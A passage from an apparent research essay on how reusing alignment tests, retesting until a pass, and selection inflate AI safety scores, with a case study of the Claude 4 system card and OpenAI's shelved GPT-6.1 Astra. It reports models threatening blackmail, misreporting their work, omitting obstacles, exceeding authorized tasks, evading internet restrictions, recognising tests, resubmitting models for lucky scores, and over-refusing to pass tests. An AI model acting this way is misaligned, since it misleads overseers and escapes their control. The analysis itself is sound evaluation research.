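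Dwork and colleagues found that, with a suitable method of releasing results, the amount of data needed to reuse a test safely depends mainly on the number of rounds in which earlier results shape later choices. Comparing a hundred checkpoints in five rounds is much less of a problem than building each of the hundred in response to the previous one's result. A follow-up, *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), showed that the amount of information released matters too. If everything a developer learned from the test fits into *b* bits, the developer could have proceeded in at most 2^*b* different ways, so the probability of a misleading result can rise by a factor of at most 2^*b*. A pass-or-fail verdict releases one bit, while a list of which of the 400 scenarios the model failed can release up to 400.

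### Why heavy reuse has often done little harm

Dwork and colleagues' 2014 paper cites contests on the website Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting through reusing a test set. Competitors there submit models repeatedly, see their scores on one test set, and receive a final ranking on another. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of a hundred Kaggle contests that found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In one contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, Blum and Hardt found that the 50 leading submissions did slightly worse on the reused test set than on the final one, though the difference was within the noise.

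Image recognition gives similar results. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test images of the ImageNet benchmark, and that the best models still transferred well to newly collected images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises these replications. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14% on new ImageNet images, but mostly because they differed from the old ones, and the models kept their ranking.

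One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the effective number of candidates. Blum and Hardt suggest another, based on their scoring rule, the Ladder. It gives a competitor a new score only if the submission beats that competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A score can improve this way only a few times before it reaches its limit, so competitors learn little about the test data, and the worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Researchers who pay attention only to clear improvements follow much the same rule without intending to.

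In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had research agents built on Claude Opus train models for eight tasks and check them repeatedly against a validation set. Some agents saw full scores, while others learned only whether each new model beat the best so far. The second group did as well or better. The researchers then gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation result by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. The agents had similar abilities in both experiments, so the difference came from their instructions and their access to the data.

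Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 models and compared hyperparameters chosen on the test set with hyperparameters chosen on a separate set. The average advantage from using the test set was smaller than the normal variation between runs in 20 of 24 cases, and the ranking of models barely changed. This is limited reassurance for alignment testing, because they drew the 30 settings in each search at random, with no choice building on an earlier one. Inflation also always pushes scores upwards, so it doesn't average out as variation between runs does. A preserved ranking helps identify the better model, but a developer checking whether the failure rate is below 1% needs an accurate score.

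The benchmarks are also much larger than most alignment tests. ImageNet has 125 times as many test items as the running example. It also has 1,000 possible labels per image, while an alignment test usually has only two, flagged or not flagged. In theoretical work, reuse does less damage when there are many possible labels.

### Twenty rounds on one selection set

Hu and Tang measured adaptive reuse directly. In their experiments, which also produced the first-round results described earlier, Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for 20 rounds, with the same selection set throughout. In each round, the model saw four of its mistakes and then wrote four new versions. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 topics, and school arithmetic. Each run started from a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question."

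Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses before the main runs and ran each setting eight times. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so the selection set influenced only which rewrites survived. Six hundred held-out items gave an estimate of the true score. In the table, inflation is that of the final instruction, and true gain is the improvement in the held-out score since the start, both in percentage points:

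| Model and task | Inflation, 16 items | Inflation, 64 items | Inflation, 256 items | True gain, 16 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, question types | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| Small model, bank messages | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Larger model, question types | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Small model, arithmetic | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

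The loops with 16 items logged steady progress on the bank messages, raising their own scores by 12.5 points on average, but the held-out score fell slightly.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang also scored every rewrite on the held-out items, and most rewrites lowered accuracy. The first rewrite of the one-sentence instruction often helped, especially on question types. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instruction, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. The loops rejected most of the harmful rewrites. In the 32 main runs with 16 items, they adopted 69 rewrites, of which 19 lowered the held-out score and 13 lowered it by at least 1.8 points, about one standard error of the held-out comparison. With 256 items, 17 of 150 adopted rewrites lowered it by at least that much.

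The hypothesis that larger selection sets reduce inflation held up in all four settings, although on the bank messages the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The other four did less well:

- Hu and Tang expected larger sets to produce larger true gains. This happened on question types but not on arithmetic.
- In exploratory runs, loops with 16 items had made the model worse at sorting bank messages. In the main runs the average loss was only 0.6 points, and half of the eight loops ended no worse than they started.
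- They expected a stricter adoption rule, which discounted each measured gain using results from a pilot study, to beat simply keeping the best rewrite. It ended 2.1 points behind.
- They also expected an advantage from choosing the rewrite on one half of the items and adopting it only if it also won on the other half. This ended 1.6 points behind.

Neither of the last two deficits was clearly different from zero. But when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on new items, the discounting rule had gained 0.77 points per decision over simple acceptance with sets of 16. A correction that improves one choice may therefore not improve a long series of choices on the same items.

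Hu and Tang found the same problem in two published tools for improving instructions. GEPA has a model study failures, proposes new versions and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches among them. In the table, the reported gain is the improvement in the validation score, on which each tool makes its choice, and the true gain is the improvement on the 600 held-out items:

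| Tool and task | Reported gain, 16 items | True gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | True gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, question types | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, bank messages | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, arithmetic | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, question types | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, bank messages | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 items, GEPA reported badly inflated scores, but the instructions it returned were about as good as those it found with 256. Hu and Tang gave every run the same number of test answers, so runs with the small set could make roughly ten times as many attempts. An inflated score therefore doesn't imply a worse search. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the inflation is not a criticism of them.

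The case closest to a developer improving an already decent model is GEPA starting from its own best earlier result. With 16 items, the reported gain was 25 points on each of two tasks, question types and bank messages. The true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points, respectively.

### Lock-in

Inflation on a reused test set grows more slowly after the first round. In Hu and Tang's loops with 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds, 11.8 in rounds 4 to 10 and 13.6 in the last ten. The likely reason, which they call *lock-in*, is that a leading candidate with a lucky score is hard to displace, because a new candidate has to beat its measured score, including the part due to luck.

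Suppose the incumbent in the running example has a true failure rate of 5% but failed only 12 of the 400 scenarios. A new recipe produces a model with a true rate of 4%, which would fail 16 scenarios on average. If its luck is unrelated to the incumbent's, it has only about a 12% chance of failing fewer than 12. If the developer ran both models on 400 new scenarios, the new model would fail fewer than the incumbent about 72% of the time.

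Lock-in can slow the growth of inflation. If a developer tests four equally good candidates in each of 20 rounds, all with unrelated errors, and always keeps the candidate with the best score so far, the final incumbent is the best of 80. The formula for equal candidates gives an inflation of 2.6 points. Counting each round's winner as a separate gain of 1.1 points would give 22 points, which is impossible when the true failure rate is only 5%.

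In a real development cycle, new candidates descend from the incumbent and may inherit the lucky results in its score. Suppose each new version behaves like the incumbent on all but ten scenarios, where the result changes at random. The developer keeps the changes that happen to raise the score and builds on them, so the inflation can keep growing. How quickly it grows depends on how much of the error in the incumbent's score the next candidates share.

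Hu and Tang's results suggest that lock-in was the stronger effect in their loops. With 16 items, the rewrites adopted in the first round were overrated by 9.1 points on average, while those that later replaced an incumbent selected on the same items were overrated by 5.2. Their model predicts 9.7 points for the later rewrites if the items had been fresh. Across all 69 adoptions, the overrating added up to about 14 points per run, compared with about 20 if every adoption had matched the fresh-item prediction. Hu and Tang describe the pattern as consistent with lock-in but did not isolate the cause.

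It is less clear whether lock-in makes the loops miss real improvements. In the last ten rounds, 14% of rewrites beat the incumbent by less than 1.8 points on the held-out items, and the loops adopted almost none of them. Some were probably real improvements, but 600 held-out items are too few to distinguish gains that small from noise. The share of rewrites with a larger advantage fell from 32% in the first round to 2.3%, which suggests that the loops were mostly running out of good rewrites to propose.

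Lock-in may even have helped. In one exploratory comparison with 64 items, Hu and Tang drew a new selection set in every round, so the incumbent lost any advantage from a lucky earlier score. These loops adopted 33 rewrites instead of 16, and a larger share were harmful. They ended with a true gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for loops that reused the same items. Each version ran only three times, so this is weak evidence. A possible explanation is that when most changes are harmful, a high bar for adoption protects the incumbent, even if the bar is high only because of luck.

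### What carries over to alignment tests

The basic mechanism should carry over, since it depends only on noisy scores and reused items. A developer who keeps choosing models using the same scenarios will tend to end up with one whose score is too high, whether the model has improved a great deal or not at all.

These amounts of inflation don't transfer directly to the running example. A score near 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points on 16 items and 3.1 on 256, so the inflation after 20 rounds was very roughly 0.4 to 1.6 standard errors. In the running example, that would be 0.5 to 1.7 points, no more than the inflation from choosing once among 16 unrelated, equally good checkpoints. This conversion assumes that checkpoints of a large model vary and share errors in the same way as rewritten instructions, which nobody has tested.

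Developers' conditions also differ from the experiments', mostly in ways that should reduce the inflation. Anthropic's behavioural audit uses about 1,150 scenarios, compared with 16 in the experiments. Retraining a model takes far longer than rewriting a paragraph, so a developer probably goes through fewer rounds on each test. People make the decisions and can reject a suspiciously good score, whereas the loops accepted any rewrite that scored higher, even by a single item.

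However, people learn more from a test than its score. A developer who reads the failed transcripts and writes training data to correct them uses much more information than the loops received, and the theory implies that this makes overfitting easier. Hu and Tang kept the model's example mistakes separate from the selection set for a related reason. Alignment audits often use the same scenarios to find a fault and to check whether the repair worked.

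Automated research could make alignment work more like these experiments. The agents described earlier, which searched for ways to repair alignment failures in small models, already went through many rounds on small benchmarks.

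## Testing until the model passes

A release gate requires a model to reach a set score, regardless of how other checkpoints did. Passing scores can still be inflated, as in the winner's curse, because developers can retest a model that fails and have no reason to continue once it passes. Statisticians call it *optional stopping* when the results decide when testing ends.

Suppose the gate in the running example allows at most 3.5% of scenarios to be flagged, which is 14 failures in 400. A model with a true failure rate of 5% does this well about one time in ten. The gate also turns away good models, since one with a true rate of 3% misses the bar more than one time in five. A developer who sees a failure can therefore believe in good faith that the model deserves another attempt. The table gives the chance of at least one pass, with 400 new scenarios for each attempt:

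| True failure rate | One attempt | Two attempts | Seven attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2% | 3% | 11% |
| 5% | 10% | 19% | 52% |
| 4% | 36% | 60% | 96% |
| 3% | 77% | 95% | over 99% |

"Testing again" can mean four different things:

| Practice | Model | Earlier results |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the test | Unchanged | Discarded |
| Adding scenarios | Unchanged | Kept in the average |
| Testing the next checkpoint | A different saved state | Belong to another model |
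| Repairing the model and retesting | Deliberately changed | Belong to the old version and guided the repair |

### Rerunning the test on the same model

With independent reruns, the 5% model has a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts and a 90% chance in 22, even though the model does not improve between attempts. If the developer discards the failures and reports only the pass, that result mostly reflects how many times the test was run.

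The developer can fix this by combining the results of every run. Seven runs of 400 scenarios make 2,800, and the 5% model will fail about 140 of them. The standard error of the combined rate is 0.4 points, so the model is very unlikely to score near 3.5%. Planned repetition is good practice for the same reason, as long as the developer averages the runs.

Reruns on the same 400 scenarios are less independent. The checkpoint described earlier, which fails half the time on 40 of the scenarios and never on the others, meets the bar in about 4% of runs, so seven reruns give it a 25% chance of passing at least once and 22 give it 60%. A model that always gave the same answers would gain nothing from a rerun. The automated researchers who resubmitted unchanged models in the hope of a higher score were relying on the remaining randomness in the models' answers.

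### Adding scenarios until the score clears the bar

A developer whose model misses the bar may suspect the test was too small and add more scenarios, counting the old results along with the new. If the 5% model misses the bar on the first 400 scenarios, it needs at most 28 failures in 800 to pass the enlarged test. A second batch raises its overall chance of passing from 9.9% to 10.7%. Further batches of 400 never take it much above 11%, because the measured rate settles near 5% as scenarios accumulate, which is 1.5 points above the bar.

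Checking the score early is much riskier. If the developer checks after every 50 scenarios and stops as soon as the score clears the bar, a model that fails 5% of scenarios has a 28% chance of passing at the first check, where it can have at most one failure. Its chance of having passed rises to 37% by 100 scenarios and 47% by 400. A pass on an enlarged test is therefore fairly good evidence if the developer first checked the score late, but poor evidence if they checked it from the start. The number of scenarios in the published result is a clue to which happened, because passes under this stopping rule usually come early.

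If a model's true rate is exactly at the 3.5% threshold, its measured rate will fluctuate around the threshold and eventually fall below it, so a developer who keeps adding scenarios is practically certain to get a pass.

### Testing the next checkpoint

When a checkpoint fails, a developer may test the next one. If every checkpoint has a true rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the arithmetic is the same as for independent reruns, and seven checkpoints give a 52% chance that at least one passes. But here the earlier failures belong to other models, so leaving them out of the report seems natural.

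The first checkpoint to pass will show 12.7 failures on average, or 3.2%, compared with its true 5%. More attempts make a pass more likely but don't inflate the passing score further, so a reader can't tell from the score whether the developer tested one checkpoint or 20. Choosing the best of a batch is different, because the inflation grows with the number of candidates. On a new set of 400 scenarios, the checkpoint that passed would miss the bar nine times out of ten.

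If the checkpoints really differ, the better ones are more likely to pass. In the group described earlier, whose true scores have a mean of 95 and a standard deviation of 0.8 points, about 15% of checkpoints would pass. Their true failure rate would average about 4.3%, so they are better on average than the rest, but most are still worse than the bar requires.

### Repairing the model and testing again

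A developer who changes the training between tests has the best reason to disregard the earlier failures, because a different model produced them. If the new training lowers the true failure rate from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of passing rises from 10% to 92%, and a pass reflects a real improvement.

Even an ineffective repair gives the model another chance to pass. Suppose a model has failed once and the developer tries five ineffective repairs. If each repaired version has an independent 10% chance of passing, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes, and the developer will probably credit the latest change. The pass is strong evidence that the repair worked only if the developer has another reason to think so, such as a comparison with the unrepaired model on new scenarios.

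### Repeated looks at accumulating data

Statisticians have studied optional stopping closely in medicine, where patients enter a trial over months or years and researchers want to stop as soon as one treatment is clearly better. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, calculated what happens when researchers test all the data so far at regular intervals and stop at the first p-value below 0.05. If there is no real difference between the treatments, the chance of a false positive grows as follows:

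| Looks at the data | Chance of at least one significant result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The false positive rate rises more slowly with repeated looks at one growing experiment than with separate experiments, because each look shares most of its data with the one before. Ten looks would give at least one false positive 19% of the time, compared with 40% for ten separate experiments.

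With unlimited checks, the chance in the table approaches 100%. The developer's 3.5% bar behaves differently because it stays a fixed distance from the true rate, so a chance pass becomes less likely as the data grow. The gap between a significance threshold and the true rate shrinks in proportion to the standard error, so random variation keeps getting chances to cross the threshold. If the developer replaces "at most 3.5% flagged" with "significantly below 5%" and keeps checking, the model is therefore almost certain to pass eventually.

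### Why a Bayesian may ignore the stopping rule

Many Bayesian statisticians hold that the reason testing stopped doesn't affect what the data show. Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963) defended this position in *Bayesian Statistical Inference for Psychological Research*. A Bayesian starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible true rate, and multiplies each of these by the probability that a model with that rate would have produced the observed data.

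Suppose one developer planned to test exactly 400 scenarios. Another checked the score after every 50 and would have stopped at the first pass, but reached it only at 400. Both end with 14 failures. If the true failure rate is *q*, the probability of any particular sequence with 14 failures and 386 clean results is

*q*¹⁴ × (1 − *q*)³⁸⁶

This is the same for both developers. The second developer's rule ends a given sequence at the same point whatever *q* is, so it can't favour one value of *q* over another. If both use the earlier prior, centred on 5% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, both should put the true rate at about 4.5%.

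The second developer's procedure would still pass a 5% model 47% of the time. This is consistent with the 4.5% figure because the two calculations answer different questions. The 47% is how often the procedure lets a bad model through, which matters to a regulator deciding whether to accept the procedure. The 4.5% is a belief about this particular model, given everything that happened in its test.

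One objection is that a Bayesian with a flat prior, which treats all values as equally likely, can keep testing until the true value looks implausible. For the data that Armitage and colleagues considered, the Bayesian's 95% range would exclude the true value exactly as often as their table shows. The usual reply is that a flat prior gives no real weight to any single value. If the developer starts by giving real weight to a specific rate, such as 5%, luck can only rarely produce strong evidence against that rate when it is true. The next part of this section sets an upper limit on how often this can happen.

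The Bayesian argument depends on keeping all the results. Someone who sees only the passing result has to consider how likely the developer was to get one. If the developer would have kept rerunning the test until the model passed, a 3% model and a 5% model were both certain to pass eventually, so knowing only that the model passed doesn't help tell them apart.

It also requires a single model, because *q* has to stand for the same quantity throughout. When the developer tests a new checkpoint or a repaired version, the earlier results are evidence about the new model only under an assumption about how similar the two are. The analysis will ignore the old failures if the developer assumes too little similarity, and will miss a real repair if the developer assumes too much.

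### Tests that allow for repeated looks

Statisticians have two main ways to limit how often a procedure goes wrong. In the first, the developer sets a total error rate in advance and divides it among a planned number of looks at the data. Pocock (1977), in *Group Sequential Methods in the Design and Analysis of Clinical Trials*, showed that researchers who plan five looks can keep the total false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 at each.

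For the running example, suppose the developer accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true rate is 5%, and plans to look after 400 and 800 scenarios. Half the budget goes to each look:

1. After 400 scenarios, pass the model if it has at most 11 failures. A 5% model does this well 1.9% of the time.
2. Otherwise test 400 more, and pass the model if it has at most 27 failures in all 800. A 5% model does this well 1.7% of the time.

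The total chance of a wrong pass is at most 3.6%. A model with a true rate of 3% would pass the second look 77% of the time, about as often as it passed the original gate, and it could also pass at the first look. But the developer may need twice as many scenarios.

The other remedy is an *anytime-valid* test, which permits a look after every scenario and doesn't require a plan. It works like a bet against the claim that the model is bad. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After each clean scenario the stake is multiplied by 0.97/0.95, or about 1.021, and after each failure by 0.03/0.05, or 0.6. These are the probabilities of each outcome for a 3% model divided by those for a 5% model. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

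0.95 × (0.97/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.03/0.05) = 0.97 + 0.03 = 1

so the bet is fair, and if the true rate is higher, the bet loses money on average. Ville (1939) proved in *Étude critique de la notion de collectif* that the chance of such a stake ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. The developer can therefore stop and pass the model whenever the stake reaches 20. That requires:

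| Scenarios so far | Most failures allowed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 0 | 0% |
| 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| 800 | 25 | 3.1% |
| 1,600 | 57 | 3.6% |

A test that checks the results only once, after exactly 400 scenarios, could allow 12 failures at the same 5% error limit, two more than the test that allows checks at any time would permit at that point. A model with a true failure rate of 3% would need about 600 scenarios on average to pass. The stake is also the number a Bayesian would use to compare the two rates. Someone who initially thought 3% and 5% were equally likely would now favour 3% by 20 to 1.

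### When the model changes between tests

These remedies limit the error for one model with one true rate. A developer who applies them during training must decide what to do with the stake when the model changes.

If the developer carries the stake over from one version to the next, a good version's results can help a bad one pass. Suppose an early checkpoint with a true failure rate of 3% has raised the stake to 15, and further training then worsens the true rate to 5%. The stake now needs to grow only from 15 to 20, and the chance that it does can be as high as 75%. Reaching 20 is still good evidence that *some* version tested so far had a failure rate below 5%, but not that the latest version, which the developer is about to release, does.

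If the stake returns to 1 for each version, each bad version has up to a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 16 bad versions passes is up to 56%. The developer could split the 5% budget evenly across versions. With 16 versions tested on 400 scenarios each, a version could then have at most 8 failures and still pass, and a good model with a true failure rate of 3% would pass only about 15% of the time. An even split also requires knowing in advance how many versions will be trained, which developers seldom do. They could instead give the first version half the budget, the next a quarter and so on, but the tenth version would then be allowed only four failures.

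Splitting the budget also requires new scenarios for every version, or 6,400 in total for 16 versions at 400 each. The calculation doesn't cover reusing the same 400 scenarios while adapting the model to the results. The main obstacles are therefore too few new scenarios and an unknown number of versions, and repairing individual failures makes both worse.

### The dispute over the Claude 4 system card

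Nostalgebraist's argument, outlined earlier, responded to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Nostalgebraist read the card as implying a stopping rule and suggested that the released model might be a "lucky roll", the first version to pass a particular set of tests, even though other versions often fail those tests and the released model often fails similar ones. The running example shows that this can happen, since the first of several equally bad checkpoints to pass usually fails a retest.

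Nostalgebraist also worried that a model would pass without any luck if it behaved well only in cases like the tests, or if it knew it was being tested and hid its aims. Nostalgebraist suspected that a company that had wrongly cleared a deceptive model might publish a very similar system card.

Part of nostalgebraist's complaint was that Apollo Research, which had advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4, never tested the released model. Anthropic believed the final model behaved better, but this didn't reassure nostalgebraist, because Anthropic had kept changing the model until it looked aligned to Anthropic. The early snapshot failed Apollo's evaluation, Anthropic made a repair, and nobody reran that test, so the result is neither a pass nor a failure for the final model.

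Several Anthropic employees answered, including co-authors of the alignment assessment. One said the description didn't fit the process:

- Most of the assessment used *adaptive* methods, in which people and automated tools search for inputs that make the model misbehave. There was often no fixed set of scenarios for the model to pass.
- Anthropic had documented some behaviours without trying hard to remove them. For the blackmail scenario it made only general changes meant to improve the model's character. Anthropic didn't understand why the model chose blackmail, and training on near-copies of the test would have been too narrow a fix.
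- The assessment wasn't a *safety case*, meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. In this co-author's view, the main argument for releasing Opus 4 was that it lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe.

The published results support the point about documentation, since a developer who tested until everything passed would be unlikely to have released a model that threatened blackmail in 84% of rollouts and then reported the figure. But the same co-author conceded that adaptive testing can have the same problem, because a developer can also keep repairing a model until its own best attacks stop working. The co-author thought Anthropic hadn't done much of this with Claude 4. A fresh search for failures is harder to pass by luck than a fixed set of 400 scenarios, but it has no agreed size or pass mark, so nobody can calculate how often a bad model would pass.

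The co-author first wrote that Anthropic had made no attempt to reduce Opus 4's tendency to take bold actions on its own initiative, then retracted this because there had been some mitigation, though probably with little effect. If someone who worked on the assessment could misremember which findings had led to changes, readers of the card have little chance of working that out.

Another co-author described the actual rule as continuing until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. This is still a stopping rule, and because it weighs problems against delay, commercial pressure could shift the bar. The co-author said the team gave more weight to tests that had not influenced training, but had not held any tests back until the end. The co-author also argued that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up during development,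 and added that the team had looked at earlier snapshots and similar past models. This is a better defence than a single pass on the final model because it uses the whole record, including failures. It is weaker against a model that becomes deceptive late in training or is careful enough not to slip up.

The remaining disagreement was about more capable future models. An Anthropic employee noted that the company's policy would require a safety case once its models reached a specified level of ability in AI research. Critics answered that if the method was too weak for the current models, it was hard to see how Anthropic would replace it in time for more capable ones. The reply that the assessment was never a safety case is now somewhat weaker, because Anthropic's 2026 *Risk Report* relies partly on its alignment assessment.

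Nostalgebraist mainly asked for tests that nobody runs until the end, when they would determine whether the model can be released. A footnote to the original note acknowledged that if such a test blocks a release, the developer will presumably fix the model, and the test will then have guided the training.

### A gate that refused: GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced the situation that footnote describes, though with its ordinary internal tests. On 28 September it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. In some tests it misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI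 reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user. She also described a trade-off. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had improved on "laziness", the habit of giving up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Fixing one fault may therefore have contributed to another, which a release check covering only laziness would have missed.

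The decision shows that failing the tests can stop a release, even at a bad time for the company. OpenAI made it on the eve of its developer conference, the same day that Anthropic launched a competing model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and continue its reinforcement learning for later GPT-6 versions. This is the fourth practice, repairing and testing again. How to interpret the next pass depends on how much the repair changed and how many versions OpenAI tested.

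OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but released the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra in October. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about obstacles. On 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI built this model from the rejected one.

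OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI was still examining how honestly its models report obstacles. In highlights quoted by thezvi, OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests. The model that passed was therefore less honest than the last released Astra in a way closely related to one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

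GPT-6.1 may have been far worse on this point, OpenAI may have accepted a small regression in return for better behaviour elsewhere, or the bar may have moved. We would need to know the bar and GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests to choose between these explanations, and OpenAI hasn't published those scores.

OpenAI probably had time for only a few rounds of major retraining before November, so a lucky pass after many rounds of retraining and retesting is less likely. It had stopped training its most capable models in late September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that it had only recently resumed. OpenAI could still have compared any number of existing checkpoints or system prompts in the meantime.

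OpenAI doesn't treat a pass as sufficient protection. GPT-6 Astra passed its gate, but OpenAI still added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of the model with tools, which takes significant computing power. Monitoring can also catch a model that passed by luck, if its failures are visible to the monitor.

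## Whether selection favours luck or models that suit the test

A score that was high by luck falls when the developer tests the model on new scenarios. But a model can score well on new scenarios every time and still misbehave in real use, if something other than good behaviour earns it the score. For example, a model that refuses almost everything will do well on a test of harmful requests, and so will a model that resists only the style of attack the test uses. A model that recognises tests may behave well only during them.

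Traits like these are lasting properties of a model, so adding scenarios of the same kind doesn't remove their effect. They raise the true score along with the measured one, so they don't count as inflation in the sense used so far. The error appears when a reader uses the score to predict behaviour outside the test.

### Names for the two problems

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people start using it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this happens:

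- **Regressional:** the measure equals the goal plus noise, so choosing a high measure also chooses high noise. The winner's curse is an example.
- **Extremal:** the measure tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. A wind gauge may read too low above the speed it was built for.
- **Causal:** someone intervenes to raise the measure and changes its relationship to the goal. A teacher who drills pupils in general test-taking skills will probably weaken the correlation between their scores on different tests.
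- **Adversarial:** an agent with different goals exploits the measure. A model that behaved well in tests in order to be released would be doing this.

Selection alone can cause the regressional and extremal effects, but the causal effect requires an intervention, such as training a model on a narrow fix.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional effect as the easiest to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. The shrinkage formula for retests is one such correction, but it treats every difference that persists across retests as a real difference between candidates. If some checkpoints recognise the test, they will score higher each time, so the calculated reliability will rise and the developer will trust the ranking more.

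Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of mistake an "ignored additional cause", meaning that the measure depends on both the goal and something its user has overlooked. If the overlooked factor varies like ordinary noise, it makes the regressional effect worse. If it doesn't, the result can be extremal.

### How much pressure a choice applies

The earlier limit of four bits for a choice among 16 checkpoints generalises to log₂ *K* bits for *K* candidates. Each bit can at most double the probability of a trait, so the best of 16 is at most 16 times as likely to have any given trait as a candidate picked at random.

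The average pressure is lower than this limit. Let *u* be a candidate's position in the score ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a random candidate all values of *u* are equally likely, and for the best of *n* candidates the probability density is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures how far one probability distribution is from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. Here that gives

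divergence = average of ln(*n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹) = ln *n* + (*n* − 1) × average of ln *u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

because ln *u* averages −1/*n* for the winners. The result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Candidates | Upper limit (bits) | Divergence (nats) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 3.62 | 5.2 |
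| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.5 |

Whether so few bits can do harm depends on how common the unwanted trait already is. Suppose that a trait lowers a checkpoint's failure rate on the test from 5% to 3% but leaves its failure rate in real use at 5%. A developer tests 16 checkpoints, each of which has the trait with the same independent probability, and keeps the one with the fewest failures:

| Share of checkpoints with the trait | Chance that the winner has it, 400 scenarios | Chance that the winner has it, 10,000 scenarios |
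|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9% | 15% |
| 5% | 37% | 56% |
| 20% | 84% | 97% |

Selection hardly matters if only one checkpoint in 10,000 has the trait. It also matters little if nearly every checkpoint has it, because training would give the released model the trait anyway. But if one in five has it, a single round of selection will usually pick a checkpoint that does. The larger test would almost eliminate the winner's curse, but it would make this problem worse, because checkpoints that suit the test would rarely score low through bad luck.

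Checkpoints from one recipe will often all have a trait or all lack it, so the choice between recipes probably matters more than the choice between neighbouring checkpoints. Training can also create a trait that no candidate had, which choosing once among existing candidates cannot do. If a developer builds the next round of candidates from the winner, those candidates may inherit its trait, so a rare trait can become common.

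### Overoptimization curves

The best-known measurements of this kind of pressure come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Using models from the GPT-3 series, they studied *reward models*, which predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments.

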